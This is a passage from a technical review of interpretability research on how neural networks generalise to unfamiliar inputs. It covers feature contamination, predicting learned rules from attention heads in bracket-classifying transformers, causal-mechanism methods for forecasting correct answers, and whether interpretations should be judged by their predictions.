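Dasgupta and colleagues argue against attributing this to the spurious correlation between gender and hair colour, because networks did much better on other training sets with the same correlation. However, those training sets included some examples of the combination used in the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's strategy. It does show that the strength of a correlation is not enough to predict extrapolation, because leaving a combination out of training has a different effect from making it rare. Worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal which strategy caused the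 errors.

### Failure without a spurious correlation

Networks may rely on irrelevant features even when they are uncorrelated with the label. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism for this. Suppose grass is equally common behind cows and camels. In a linear classifier, the cow pictures raise the weight for grass and the camel pictures lower it, so the effects cancel out on average. But a ReLU unit that responds mainly to cows is off for most camel pictures, so those pictures don't change its weights, and its weight for grass increases overall.

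This does little harm while the backgrounds stay the same. Suppose the unit computes max(0, cow + background), and the background feature lies between 0 and 1 in training. A cow with strength 0.8 on a background of 0.5 gives 1.3. If the background feature falls to −0.9 in new pictures, the same cow strength gives a sum of −0.1, so the unit outputs zero and fails to detect the cow.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens in networks with one hidden layer under certain assumptions about the data, and that linear networks don't have the problem. In their model, the background features become negative in the new data, which is a severe change. The proof shows that a network can fail without any spurious correlation, but not how often real failures have this cause.

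Zhang and colleagues also trained new networks to reproduce the activations of pre-trained ones such as CLIP, which cope well with unfamiliar pictures. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but on unfamiliar versions of ImageNet they closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. They argue that spurious correlations can't explain the rest of the gap, because any such correlations in the original's activations should affect the original and the copy similarly.

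Contamination is one possible explanation. A simpler one is that the copies learned what the original does on the training pictures, which doesn't determine what it does on other pictures. Either way, the result casts doubt on predicting generalisation from activations on familiar inputs, since two networks can have similar activations on those inputs and still differ on others.

### Predicting a network's rule

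A more direct approach is to train many networks on an ambiguous task and try to predict which rule each has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string was either correctly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify them by counting the brackets or by checking the nesting. The test strings had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, such as "())(", so the two rules gave different answers.

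All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on the test strings most followed one rule or the other. To predict which, Li and colleagues examined the attention heads, which determine how much information a transformer takes from each position. Some heads distinguished positions by whether the string up to that point contained more closing brackets than opening ones. In "())(", for example, this is true only at the third bracket. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on the test strings. Including information about the heads made the predictions more accurate than using only the network's size and training settings.

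Ablation showed that some of these heads suppressed the nesting rule instead of carrying it out, so a researcher who relied only on the correlation might have tried to repair the network by strengthening the wrong heads. In another experiment, with 79 language models that turned statements into questions, an attention pattern again predicted which rule the models would follow, but ablating it didn't change what they did. The pattern didn't cause the behaviour, but a researcher who relied only on ablation would have discarded a useful predictor.

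Some one-layer networks followed neither rule on the test strings and instead accepted any string that began with an opening bracket, a rule they did not use on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that this rule comes from a circuit that the network used early in training and later learned to suppress, but only on familiar inputs. The effects of ablation on familiar strings were also only weakly related to its effects on the test strings. Both findings limit what even a careful study of familiar inputs can reveal.

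It is unclear how to apply this method to a large model. Li and colleagues could check their idea on hundreds of similar networks, but someone with a single commercial model has nothing similar to compare it with.

### Predicting which answers will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) set the narrower goal of predicting whether a language model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt is correct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. A systematic solution would check whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Huang and colleagues used prompts with dollar prices to locate these two intermediate results in the activations, then changed the prompts, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

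For each new prompt, they copied the part of the activations that should hold the intermediate results into runs on familiar prompts. If those runs then gave the same answer as the new prompt, the answer probably came from the known mechanism and was likely to be right. If they didn't, the model had probably reached its answer in some other way. The score is an average over familiar prompts:

P(answer | V) = average over B of P(answer | V, B)

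V stands for the copied activations and B for everything else in the familiar run. On unfamiliar prompts, this method improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes chosen without considering causation.

These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it, probably because the two studies had different aims. Li and colleagues compared many networks to find out which rule each had learned, while Huang and colleagues checked whether one model was using a known mechanism on a particular prompt. Huang and colleagues' method requires running the model on that prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but can't list the model's failures in advance. It also requires an existing account of how the model solves the task, and researchers have only a partial one for some of the more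 open-ended tasks.

### Should prediction be the standard?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a neuron causes a model to choose the masculine form when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron could be detecting doctors, which would make the translation biased, or men, which would not. Ablating it on the training data would give the same result in both cases, so only a sentence about a female doctor, or a man with another job, can show which interpretation is right.

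This example is invented, but something similar has happened with a real model. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model using different kinds of text. A feature for refusing requests, which they had identified from chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and conclude that none meets them all. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe" for prediction. They rate attention patterns as failing all three, which seems inconsistent with Li and colleagues' success in predicting rules from attention. The rating may be fair for the usual practice of looking at a single attention map, but it is too harsh for patterns that researchers define beforehand and test on hundreds of networks.

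Li and colleagues also want to judge interpretations by their predictions for new inputs, and they accept that a predictive pattern may not describe the real mechanism. That is reasonable for deciding whether to use a network. But an interpretation that predicts well can still be a poor guide to repairing the network, which requires knowing the cause, as the heads that suppressed the nesting rule show.

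Predicting that a network will probably follow the nesting rule is much easier than guaranteeing that it will never deliberately misbehave. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares such a guarantee to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every input in a given range. It says that current methods fall well short of the understanding needed to prove anything non-trivial about large, general AI systems.
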